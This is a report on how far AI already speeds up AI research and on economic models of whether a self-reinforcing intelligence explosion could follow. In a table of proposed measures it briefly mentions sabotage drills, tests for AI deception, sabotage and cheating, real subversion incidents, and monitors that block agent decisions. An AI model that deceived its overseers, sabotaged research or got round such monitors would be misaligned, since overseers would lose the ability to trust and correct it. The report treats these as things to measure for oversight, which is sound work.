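If the amount of useful code grows 8 times while the human work of planning and checking stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8^a, where a is the importance of code. Output doubles if a is one third and grows 2.8 times if a is one half. If the new code is so verbose that 8 times as many lines are worth only 4 times as much, output grows 1.6 times when a is one third.

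Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied economic models to Anthropic's 8-fold increase, and all of them gave an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. He assumed that a line of code was as useful as one written before 2025. He said that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

Even if the quality of the code has not fallen, some of it may be less important. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic cites the project as work that would not otherwise have happened, so it was presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

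Anthropic avoided part of this problem in a March poll of 130 research staff by asking about projects they would have worked on anyway. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. A METR survey in May gave estimates of 1.4 to 2 times.

METR has good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. They were using the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown is no guide to the effect of today's agents, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to treat such estimates with caution. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found it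 weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 per cent of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each is about 1.7 times as productive. The same reasoning gives about 1.4 for computing power. Both figures fall within METR's range, but the calculation assumes that output is proportional to headcount or computing power. If a team's last few members add less than its first, the implied gain is smaller. Staff who have built their working habits around agents may also overestimate the gain, because losing the agents suddenly would hurt them more than never having had them.

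AI can speed up researchers' own work much more than it speeds up research as a whole. Suppose 40 per cent of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes everything else 4 times faster. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.6/4, or 55 per cent, of its former time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if everything else became instant, the project would run only 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of researchers' time, and computing power to limit research more once other bottlenecks ease. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown.

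Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR researchers who later worked inside the company estimated a nearly twofold speed-up in its capability index, with a range consistent with both Anthropic's statement and a full doubling.

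OpenAI's figures show a wider gap between activity and progress. Its researchers' use of agent time rose 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays a day, but its internal capability index has risen only a little faster than Epoch's index for the whole field. Some of the effect may not have appeared yet, because research done in the autumn may not reach models until 2027. Todd similarly judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

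### Tests from outside the companies

Researchers outside the companies have tried to test whether AI can do a whole piece of research. Most tests use narrow tasks that software can score, and the usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to peer reviewers, who are overworked and often disagree. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used "shadow evaluations". They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' own authors graded the results.

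The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a similar result.

Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training, and the graders knew the questions unusually well. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, as authors who had spent months on one approach, may have undervalued others. The models were also older than GPT-6 Astra. In Anthropic's supervision experiment, by contrast, the agents had a number to improve and could tell whether each attempt had helped. Agents given an open question also have to work out what would count as a good answer, which these agents could not do.

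The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September that OpenAI's data showed little improvement on real research tasks. OpenAI wrote that success rates had generally risen from January to July. The doubling of unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October also suggests a rise. But it does not refute Naam's later claim that the length of task agents can complete with 80 per cent success has grown slowly. If agents still fail at more than a fifth of quite short tasks, that length stays short even when their success on longer tasks doubles. An agent that succeeds about half the time may help a researcher who can check the result and try again, but one who wants to leave the agent alone overnight needs a success rate closer to 80 per cent.

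### What an outsider could check

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, whether this speeds up progress, and whether people can still oversee the work.

| Measure | What it records | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Research tests | AI's performance on research tasks | Run them |
| Controlled comparisons | AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Run them, at considerable cost |
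| Sabotage drills | How often safeguards catch an AI told to subvert research | Little without access to company systems |
| Misalignment tests | Tendencies to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Run them on models they can use |
| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Estimate it from published results |
| Staff surveys | Reported use of AI and gains from it | Design the questions |
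| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a large training run | Design the questions |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including checking AI's work | Supply the tracking software |
| Defects | Errors in AI's work, and when people found them | Little without company records |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Little without company records |
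| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Estimate numbers from public profiles |
| Use of computing | Shares for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Make rough estimates from spending |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Little without company accounts |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Little without company records |

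Outsiders can check what models are able to do much more easily than what companies use them for. Headcount is easier to check than other evidence of use, but it is hard to interpret. Fewer researchers could be a sign of automation, yet Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable before AI can do the whole job, so a company might hire more of them. The capital share should rise as AI replaces human work, but it would also rise if a company ran larger training runs. A record of how researchers spend their time would be more direct evidence, particularly if it showed them moving from writing code to checking AI's work.

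Anthropic and OpenAI already publish partial versions of several measures. Anthropic reported that about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety work in one week of July, and that its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' decisions in August. Counting subversion incidents would also require someone to separate attempted sabotage from ordinary mistakes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the companies have not proposed levels at which such measures would trigger limits on their work.

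*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said in January that evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Companies have released much more since then, and METR has worked inside Anthropic, but the companies still decide what the public sees. Cunningham and colleagues, who use reported uplift to estimate the strength of the feedback loop, want to know what share of technical advances AI produces. OpenAI's interviews about the ideas behind Astra provide some evidence on this but give no percentage.

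Even complete figures could give little warning of an acceleration. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated nearly all its research but still needs people for one task, such as setting the direction. Most measures would show extensive automation while progress remained slow. If AI then learned to do that last task, progress could speed up dramatically, although the measures would hardly change.

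## How strong the feedback loop is

Even if AI does most of the work of AI research, progress may not accelerate. Each advance in AI speeds up the search for the next one, but the next one is usually harder to find. The strength of the feedback loop depends on which effect is larger.

### The premise that Good left out

An ultraintelligent machine that could design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, though Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. Eth and Davidson (2025) show this with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* In the model, AI systems each write one research paper a month and run on a fixed stock of chips. The first two papers contain enough new ideas to double the systems' efficiency, so the chips that ran one system can now run two.

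Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before, and doubles the number of systems writing them. One system writes the two papers needed for the first doubling in two months. Two systems then write the six papers for the second in three months, and four systems write the 18 for the third in four and a half months. The systems keep improving their own design, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

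If each doubling of efficiency takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Each is a quarter shorter than the one before, so in the model infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas still get harder to find, but the doublings speed up because each one also doubles the number of researchers. They would slow down if each took more than twice as many papers as the last. Good's argument therefore needs the further premise that this factor stays below two.

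### An equation for ideas

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces growth, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the amount of research labour, the constant θ sets the overall pace, and A is algorithmic efficiency, not capability. A doubles when researchers can train an equally good model with half the computing power. By one measure, algorithmic progress cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2 about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

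The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up with extra research labour. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones, and negative if those discoveries have mainly used up the easy ideas.

With a team of constant size, the percentage growth rate of efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(φ−1), so it falls over time whenever φ is below 1. Economists have found φ to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have needed more and more researchers to keep growing steadily. The ratio λ/(1 − φ), called the return to research, determines how many more. If it is 0.5, the number of researchers must quadruple each time efficiency doubles to keep growth from slowing. If it is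 1, the number must double, and if it is 2, it must rise by about 40%.

Eth and Davidson then ask what happens when AI replaces the researchers. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to their efficiency, so L is proportional to A:

dA/dt = k × A^(λ+φ)

This is the growth equation that can reach infinity in finite time, with λ + φ as its exponent. The exponent is above 1 exactly when the return to research is above 1. With a return of 0.5, each doubling of efficiency requires four times as many researchers, but AI supplies only twice as many.

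Eth and Davidson estimate the return from historical data by comparing doublings of efficiency with doublings of all the research done so far. They call this return r too, but it differs from the exponent r in the growth equation. Most of their figures come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
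| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic problem | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4, very roughly |

Image recognition is the closest of these to today's AI, and its 90 per cent range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4, because measures of efficiency miss new abilities and improvements made after the main training. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers gained computing power every year and a loop through software alone would not have that help. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range spans the threshold. Eth and Davidson put the chance of an explosion at 30 to 60 per cent if hardware stopped growing once AI could do all AI research.

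Progress could still be fast even if the return were below 1. Suppose the return is 0.7 and the first doubling of AI software efficiency takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but efficiency still improves about 30-fold in just under a year.

### Three numbers that multiply

AI has not replaced AI researchers yet, so an estimate for today also has to include how much better models help the people who still lead the work. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would speed up with no growth in outside inputs such as people and computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it happens if:

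return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each of the three is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. Multiplying the three together gives the strength of the loop.

If progress is steady, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year. Research effort combines human researchers, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers, ideally weighted by what companies spend on each. The number of staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that effort triples too, which makes the return ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

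To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they assume that doubling efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its training compute, which lets them use the relationship between compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model gains about 6.5 points on the index each time its compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so the response is 6.5. Tripling compute adds about 7 points.

The middle number is how much one more point on the index adds to research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence on it. If the other two numbers are 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise the productivity of Anthropic's research by more than about 15 per cent.

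Cunningham and colleagues make a rough check against recent history. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If uplift has since reached the fourfold level Anthropic's staff reported, each point has added (ln 4)/16 = 0.0866 to its logarithm, which raises uplift by about 9 per cent. Multiplying 0.0866 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56. Tripling efficiency would then multiply research effort by only 1.9, but effort would have to triple to keep up with the rising difficulty.

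With a loop of this strength, AI could still speed up a company's research considerably, even though the acceleration would fade without more people and chips. In Yudkowsky's chain of improvements, if each improvement leads to an average of 0.56 more, the first results in about 2.3 in total, including itself. Similarly, if people and chips keep increasing, a loop of 0.56 would eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help.

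### How far the answer moves with the inputs

Cunningham and colleagues did not publish the loop strengths below. They come from putting different values into their formula.

| Assumption changed | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| None: fourfold uplift, efficiency and research effort both triple each year | 0.56 |
| Uplift is twofold | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift applies to only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
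| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, research effort still triples | 1.2 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year and uplift is twofold | 0.59 |
| All of the fourfold uplift came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is a self-assessment, and METR's survey of technical workers gave only 1.4 to 2 times. They also point out that human labour is only part of what goes into research. Researchers' pay has made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour has the same weight in research effort, a fourfold uplift raises total effort only 1.6 times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending in general, which would give a loop strength of 0.39. But the staff Anthropic polled may already have allowed for time spent waiting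 for experiments, in which case weighting for labour's share would count that delay twice.

The tenfold figure for algorithmic progress comes from a 2026 estimate that covers all AI software, including improvements made after the main training, and it is hard to reconcile with the index. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If efficiency had also grown tenfold a year, a response of 6.5 would imply a gain of about 25 points a year, but Epoch measured only 14 or 15. Threefold efficiency growth would imply a gain of about 17 points. If the response were about 4, the tenfold figure would fit the index, and the loop strength would be about 0.7 instead of 1.2. This check is uncertain because companies have released little information about training compute since 2024.

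Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grows faster and efficiency growth does not speed up, the return to research is below 1.

A stronger reason to doubt that the loop's strength is still below 1 is that 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, while the current strength depends on what the latest points added. Cunningham and colleagues think each point is adding more than before, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If all of a fourfold uplift from AI came over the last eight points, the recent loop strength would be 1.1. If the uplift was twofold, it would be 0.56. The calculation from the average is therefore better evidence about the whole period since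 February 2025 than about the present.

Another way to estimate the middle number is to compare better AI researchers with more of them. Research from 2023 implies that one more point on the index is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Even at 30 per cent, the share would have to be about half for the loop to reach 1, and at 15 per cent no share would be enough. No company has published its share, and newer models could give quite different figures from the 2023 research.

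### Experiments, scale and data

These calculations treat the three numbers as fixed, but a bottleneck would lower at least one of them as AI improves. A shortage of computing power for experiments would lower the middle number. Suppose that research effort is 2/(1/K + 1/L), where K is computing power and L is labour, and both start at 1. If computing power stays the same, four times as much labour raises research effort only 1.6 times, and even unlimited labour only doubles it, because the extra researchers have ideas that they cannot test.

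The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is 0.5 in this example. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if labour and computing are complements and computing is fixed, better software alone can cause an explosion only if φ is above 1. In that case a human team of constant size could have caused one too, which they find fairly implausible.

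Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing got cheaper relative to wages, the companies used more of it per employee. The size of this change gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace computing. When they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

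Neither estimate deserves much weight, because both rely on 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The gap between them is more informative because it shows the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

Eth and Davidson give reasons to think that AI research could speed up even if computing for experiments is limited. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, and AI researchers could design experiments more carefully or stop them as soon as the result was clear. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing needed for each experiment of a given size. But if a company uses the same algorithms to make its largest models more powerful, experiments near that level still need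 as much computing as before. Companies could test how far limited computing slows research by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could at least ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that complement one another, some of which only people can do. Better technology makes AI cheaper to run and reduces the share of tasks that need people. Because the tasks are complements, making AI cheaper helps less and less unless AI can also take over the human tasks. The model leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments.

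A different bottleneck affects how much capability improves as efficiency rises. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that many algorithmic improvements bring large gains only in large training runs. Developers at the largest scale became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller ones gained far less. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would find such improvements harder to use, and also harder to discover because they may look modest in small tests.

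Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, capability rises to 100 as A rises to 10, and then stops however good the algorithms become. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), found little evidence that better algorithms changed how performance scales with model size and data. Cunningham and colleagues agree with Gundlach and colleagues about past progress but doubt that it determines what will happen in the future. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If the supply of chips were fixed, they or their AI systems could look for algorithms that suit that supply.

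Data could also hold the loop back. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Companies can probably gain only once from filtering existing text better. But AI might supply more of the data and practice tasks for later training, so this bottleneck is less certain than a shortage of chips.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

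AI is likely to speed up easily checked parts of AI development, such as making a program run faster, much more than the design of new kinds of model. This imbalance can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI has not improved hold it back. Some of the easily checked parts also have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

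METR's test on the small language model fits this pattern, since the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This is evidence that running more agents does not yet strengthen the loop much, at least on code that people have already improved a lot.

Even if the loop becomes self-sustaining, only the narrow capabilities that help to improve AI may accelerate. Broad capabilities may improve less and less with each gain in efficiency. Suppose the exponent in the growth equation for algorithmic efficiency, A, is 1.2, but each 1 per cent gain in A lowers the response of broad capability to efficiency by 0.3 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues add the two effects to get 0.9. Because this is below 1, broad capability would grow at a falling rate even as algorithmic efficiency accelerated. People might then see rapid progress in mathematics and programming but slow progress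 in messier work.

The gap need not last, because an AI that is good only at optimising algorithms might find one that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost every task.

### The loop through revenue and computing

The calculation so far holds computing power fixed, but more capable AI raises a company's income, which the company can use to buy chips and train better models. This loop can run even if nobody improves an algorithm. Some of the chips also run experiments and AI researchers, which strengthens the research loop. In April 2026 the economists Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a general theory of such connected loops, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI.

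The strengths of these channels add up, so the total can exceed 1 even if no single channel does. If the research loop is at 0.56, the others have to contribute 0.44 for the total to reach 1. If extra computing helps only through training, and capability responds to it at 6.5, each point on the index would have to raise the company's budget by about 7 per cent (0.44/6.5).

AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which is also growth of about 7 per cent per index point if the index rises by 15 points a year. This suggests the combined loop could be much closer to 1 than the research loop alone, but it doesn't show that the combined loop has reached 1. Revenue also grows because more people try the products, and investors still provide most of the money these companies spend. The calculation assumes that a company can buy more chips without driving up their price, which is more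 realistic for one company than for the whole industry.

### Why fast progress does not reveal the loop's strength

Measuring the pace of AI progress is easier than estimating any of these numbers, but the pace alone cannot show whether the loop is above 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that rapid growth is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that it is. In his model, capability is a logarithmic measure of how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of research tasks. The strength of the loop is:

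R = χa/σ

The gain a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The fraction χ is the share of this gain that reaches the next system after testing, review and training. The hardening rate σ is how much harder further progress becomes as capability rises. If capability is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, R equals the product of three numbers in Cunningham and colleagues' condition.

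Suppose a small improvement could make research 8 per cent more productive, half of this gain reaches the next system, and the remaining problems become 5 per cent harder. R is then 4/5, or 0.8. A company that doubles its staff and computing may progress twice as fast, but its R is still 0.8 because the gains and the difficulties both arrive twice as fast. If three quarters of the gain reaches the next system at a slower company, its R is 1.2. That company's progress is self-reinforcing, although it may look less impressive than its rival's for years.

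Burtsev illustrates this with five scenarios that differ only in the gain a. He places AGI halfway to the limit of the current research approach and superintelligence four fifths of the way. He assumes that AGI would take 24 years if AI did not help with research.

| Scenario | Gain a | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| R always below 1 | 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
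| R slightly above 1 for a while | 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Stronger temporary loop | 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong loop | 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the values for illustration, and nobody has measured a, χ or σ, so these scenarios are not forecasts. In the third scenario R rises above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, so an observer might never notice a takeoff. R eventually falls in the stronger scenarios too, because progress in the model gets harder and harder near a fixed limit. A new research approach could move that limit and start another period of acceleration.

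The claim that extra staff and computing leave R unchanged also depends on the model. Burtsev accepts that more computing could raise χ by letting a company test more of its AI systems' ideas. His argument against using the pace as evidence still holds, because a larger budget could also produce a fast curve. A better test would be whether each new generation of AI raises research productivity by more than the last one did, after allowing for changes in staff, computing and the difficulty of the problems.

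Such a test would have to cover more than one company. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other, because researchers change jobs, publish papers and use each other's models. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a loop strength of 1.1.

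## How long one turn of the feedback loop takes

When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, each pass of the sound around the feedback loop takes about a tenth of a second, so fifty passes take about five seconds. If someone moves the microphone to 3 metres and turns the volume down so that each pass amplifies the sound as much as before, the sound grows by the same amount in about half a second. How fast the sound grows therefore depends on how long each pass takes as well as how much each pass amplifies it.

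Ord calls the length of one turn the generation time. In population studies, the term means the average age of parents when their children are born. In AI research, it is the time between an improved AI system starting to help with the research and a better system that it helped to build starting to do the same.

### Generation time and doubling time

People usually describe the pace of AI progress with a doubling time, which mixes the length of a turn with the gain it brings. If a turn takes a time T and multiplies capability by g, the doubling time is:

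D = T / log₂ g

In Ord's example, one loop has a generation time of one second and doubles its input, while another has a generation time of two seconds and quadruples it. Both have a doubling time of one second, because quadrupling is two doublings.

The difference matters most when the gains keep growing. Suppose each turn takes a year and squares capability, so capability rises from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The doubling time falls from 12 months in the first year to 6, 3 and 1.5 months in the next three. It keeps shrinking towards zero, but capability is finite at every date because only one turn happens each year.

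We therefore can't infer how long a turn takes from the published doubling times for METR's time horizon. METR's finding that Anthropic's capability index had risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before is ambiguous in the same way, because the turns may have become shorter or each may have brought a larger gain.

### Fitting infinitely many turns into a finite time

The growth equation dA/dt = kA^r assumes that every gain in capability immediately speeds up the search for the next one. The worked example with r = 2 reached infinity in year 10. If gains instead take effect only once a year, each year adds 0.1 × A², where A is the value at the start of that year. A is then only about 6 in year 10. It reaches about 16,000 in year 15 and grows faster after that, but it never becomes infinite.

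Ord worked out what a loop with separate turns needs in order to produce a singularity. Call the length of the nth turn Tₙ and the capability it adds ΔAₙ. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when both of these conditions hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

If the turn lengths add up without limit, only finitely many turns finish before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount to capability, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never rise by more than that total, however many turns there are. If the turn lengths have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many turns finish before a certain date and take capability past every level. Ord calls the requirement that the turn lengths have a finite total the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided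 a journey into infinitely many ever-shorter steps.

A feedback loop whose turns shorten too slowly never produces a singularity, however much each turn multiplies capability. Suppose the first turn takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The lengths approach zero, but their sum grows without limit. About 12,000 turns fit into the first ten years and about 272 million into the first twenty. In one of Ord's examples, a loop with these turn lengths has no singularity even though each turn multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is the current capability level. A system at level 10 would improve about a thousandfold in one turn, and the multiplier for the next turn would have more than 3,000 digits.

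But even tiny gains are enough to make capability infinite in a finite time if the turns shrink slightly faster. Suppose the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years instead of 1/n, which makes the thousandth turn about 7 per cent shorter. All the turns together then take about 100.6 years. If the nth turn adds only 1/n to capability, the first 272 million turns add just 20 in total, but capability still becomes infinite by the end of those 100.6 years.

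Ord concludes that a loop with separate turns can easily outpace every exponential, but that it will normally do so without reaching infinity.

### Machines that speed up their own designers

A model in which research speeds up its own next round is older than most of this debate. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Once the artificial ones match the human ones, the doubling time falls to two years. Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of machine learning, wrote this as two equations:

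dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

Here c is the size of the whole community of computer scientists, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on AI. Both c and x start at 1, and the constant 0.173 makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much AI as the entire human community, and c reaches infinity in under five years. This takes about 11 years with a tenth of the spending, and between 21 and 22 years with a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time less than five times as long, because falling prices soon matter more than the budget.

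Solomonoff didn't expect an actual infinity, because an infinity in science usually means that the equations break down nearby. But he thought the scientific community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the result to introducing a century's advances, from relativity to the laser, in a single year.

Ord restates the model turn by turn. Suppose AI does all the research needed to make computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

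This argument doesn't require speed to double on every turn. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) found that growth is exponential if computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge, but reaches a singularity if it is proportional to the square of that knowledge. Suppose each turn adds the same amount of knowledge and the first takes a year. In the squared case, the nth turn takes 1/n² years, and all the turns together take about 1.64 years. The tenth generation of machines would be 100 times as fast as the first, compared with 512 times if speed doubled every turn.

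In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Hans Moravec (2003) later looked for the exact border between growth rules that produce a singularity and those that do not. He found it very close to the rule A log A, which stays finite at every date. Raising the logarithmic factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity. Ord found the same narrow border between turns of the loop that shrink fast enough to produce a singularity and turns that do not.

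None of these models sets a minimum length for a turn. If every turn takes at least three months, Ord's version of Solomonoff's model has a very different outcome.

| Year | Speed with no minimum turn | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |

With the minimum, growth settles at four doublings a year, or sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth. Nobody could have told the two curves apart from the speeds alone until the last three months.

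A delay also limits growth in Burtsev's model, even when the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Let R be the strength of the loop and τ the time before an improvement returns as better research. The fastest rate at which the effect of an extra improvement can grow is:

ln R / τ

If R is 1.2 and τ is six months, the effect can grow by at most 44 per cent a year, because it can be multiplied by 1.2 only twice in that time. Hiring more researchers brings growth closer to this limit but never past it. Halving the delay to three months raises the limit to 107 per cent.

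### What keeps real turns long

AI companies run several feedback loops at once, and some take much longer per turn than others. Ord's rough estimates are seconds for improving a scaffold (the software that manages a model's prompts and tools), months for improving pre-training, and decades for replacing the current method of printing the finest patterns on chips. Fine-tuning an existing model and designing a new chip fall in between.

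| What AI improves | Length of a turn | What stops it getting much shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds and prompts | Seconds at the fastest | Running the new version on enough tasks to see whether it is better |
| Fine-tuning | Between scaffolds and pre-training | Generating practice attempts, checking them and updating the model |
| Pre-training | Months | The training run itself, and the tests before and after it |
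| Chip design | Between pre-training and new manufacturing methods | Making the chip in an existing factory, testing it and installing it |
| Chip factories and their machines | Up to decades | Physical experiments, construction and a long chain of suppliers |

AI could shorten most of these turns, though probably not to zero. Each update in a training run starts from the result of the last, so adding chips cannot shorten the run indefinitely. More efficient algorithms can help, and Eth and Davidson have considered AI systems that repeatedly make their own training faster. Ord expects such improvements to reach a fixed limit eventually. A company that doubles its training efficiency could train the same model in half the time, but competition often favours training a better model in the same time.

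The fastest loops change the least because they leave most of the system as it was. An agent might rewrite its own scaffold every few seconds, but the model inside the scaffold stays the same. Suppose the agent's score starts at 100 and the rewrites add 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time. The score will never pass 120, however many rewrites the agent makes. Scaffolds therefore come close to meeting Ord's condition on turn lengths but are likely to fail his condition on gains. Chip factories have far more room for improvement, but their turns are very long.

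The loops also depend on one another. A better pre-trained model gives the scaffold loop new room for improvement, so a burst of quick gains may follow each new model. Long-run progress then depends on how often the slower loop produces a new model, even if most of the visible changes come from the faster one.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would start as exponential growth at human speed, change to a faster exponential, and eventually level off. A minimum turn length explains this course, because the growth rate climbs only while turns are getting shorter and stops climbing once they reach their minimum.

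Suppose that a turn takes a year at the human pace and doubles capability. Once AI starts to take over, each turn is 10 per cent shorter than the last. With no minimum turn length, infinitely many turns would fit into ten years. If the minimum is three months, the turns stop shrinking after a little less than eight years, and capability then grows sixteenfold a year instead of twofold. This growth lasts until the system approaches some limit, which could come from its hardware, algorithms or training data and may be well below the best intelligence that physics allows.

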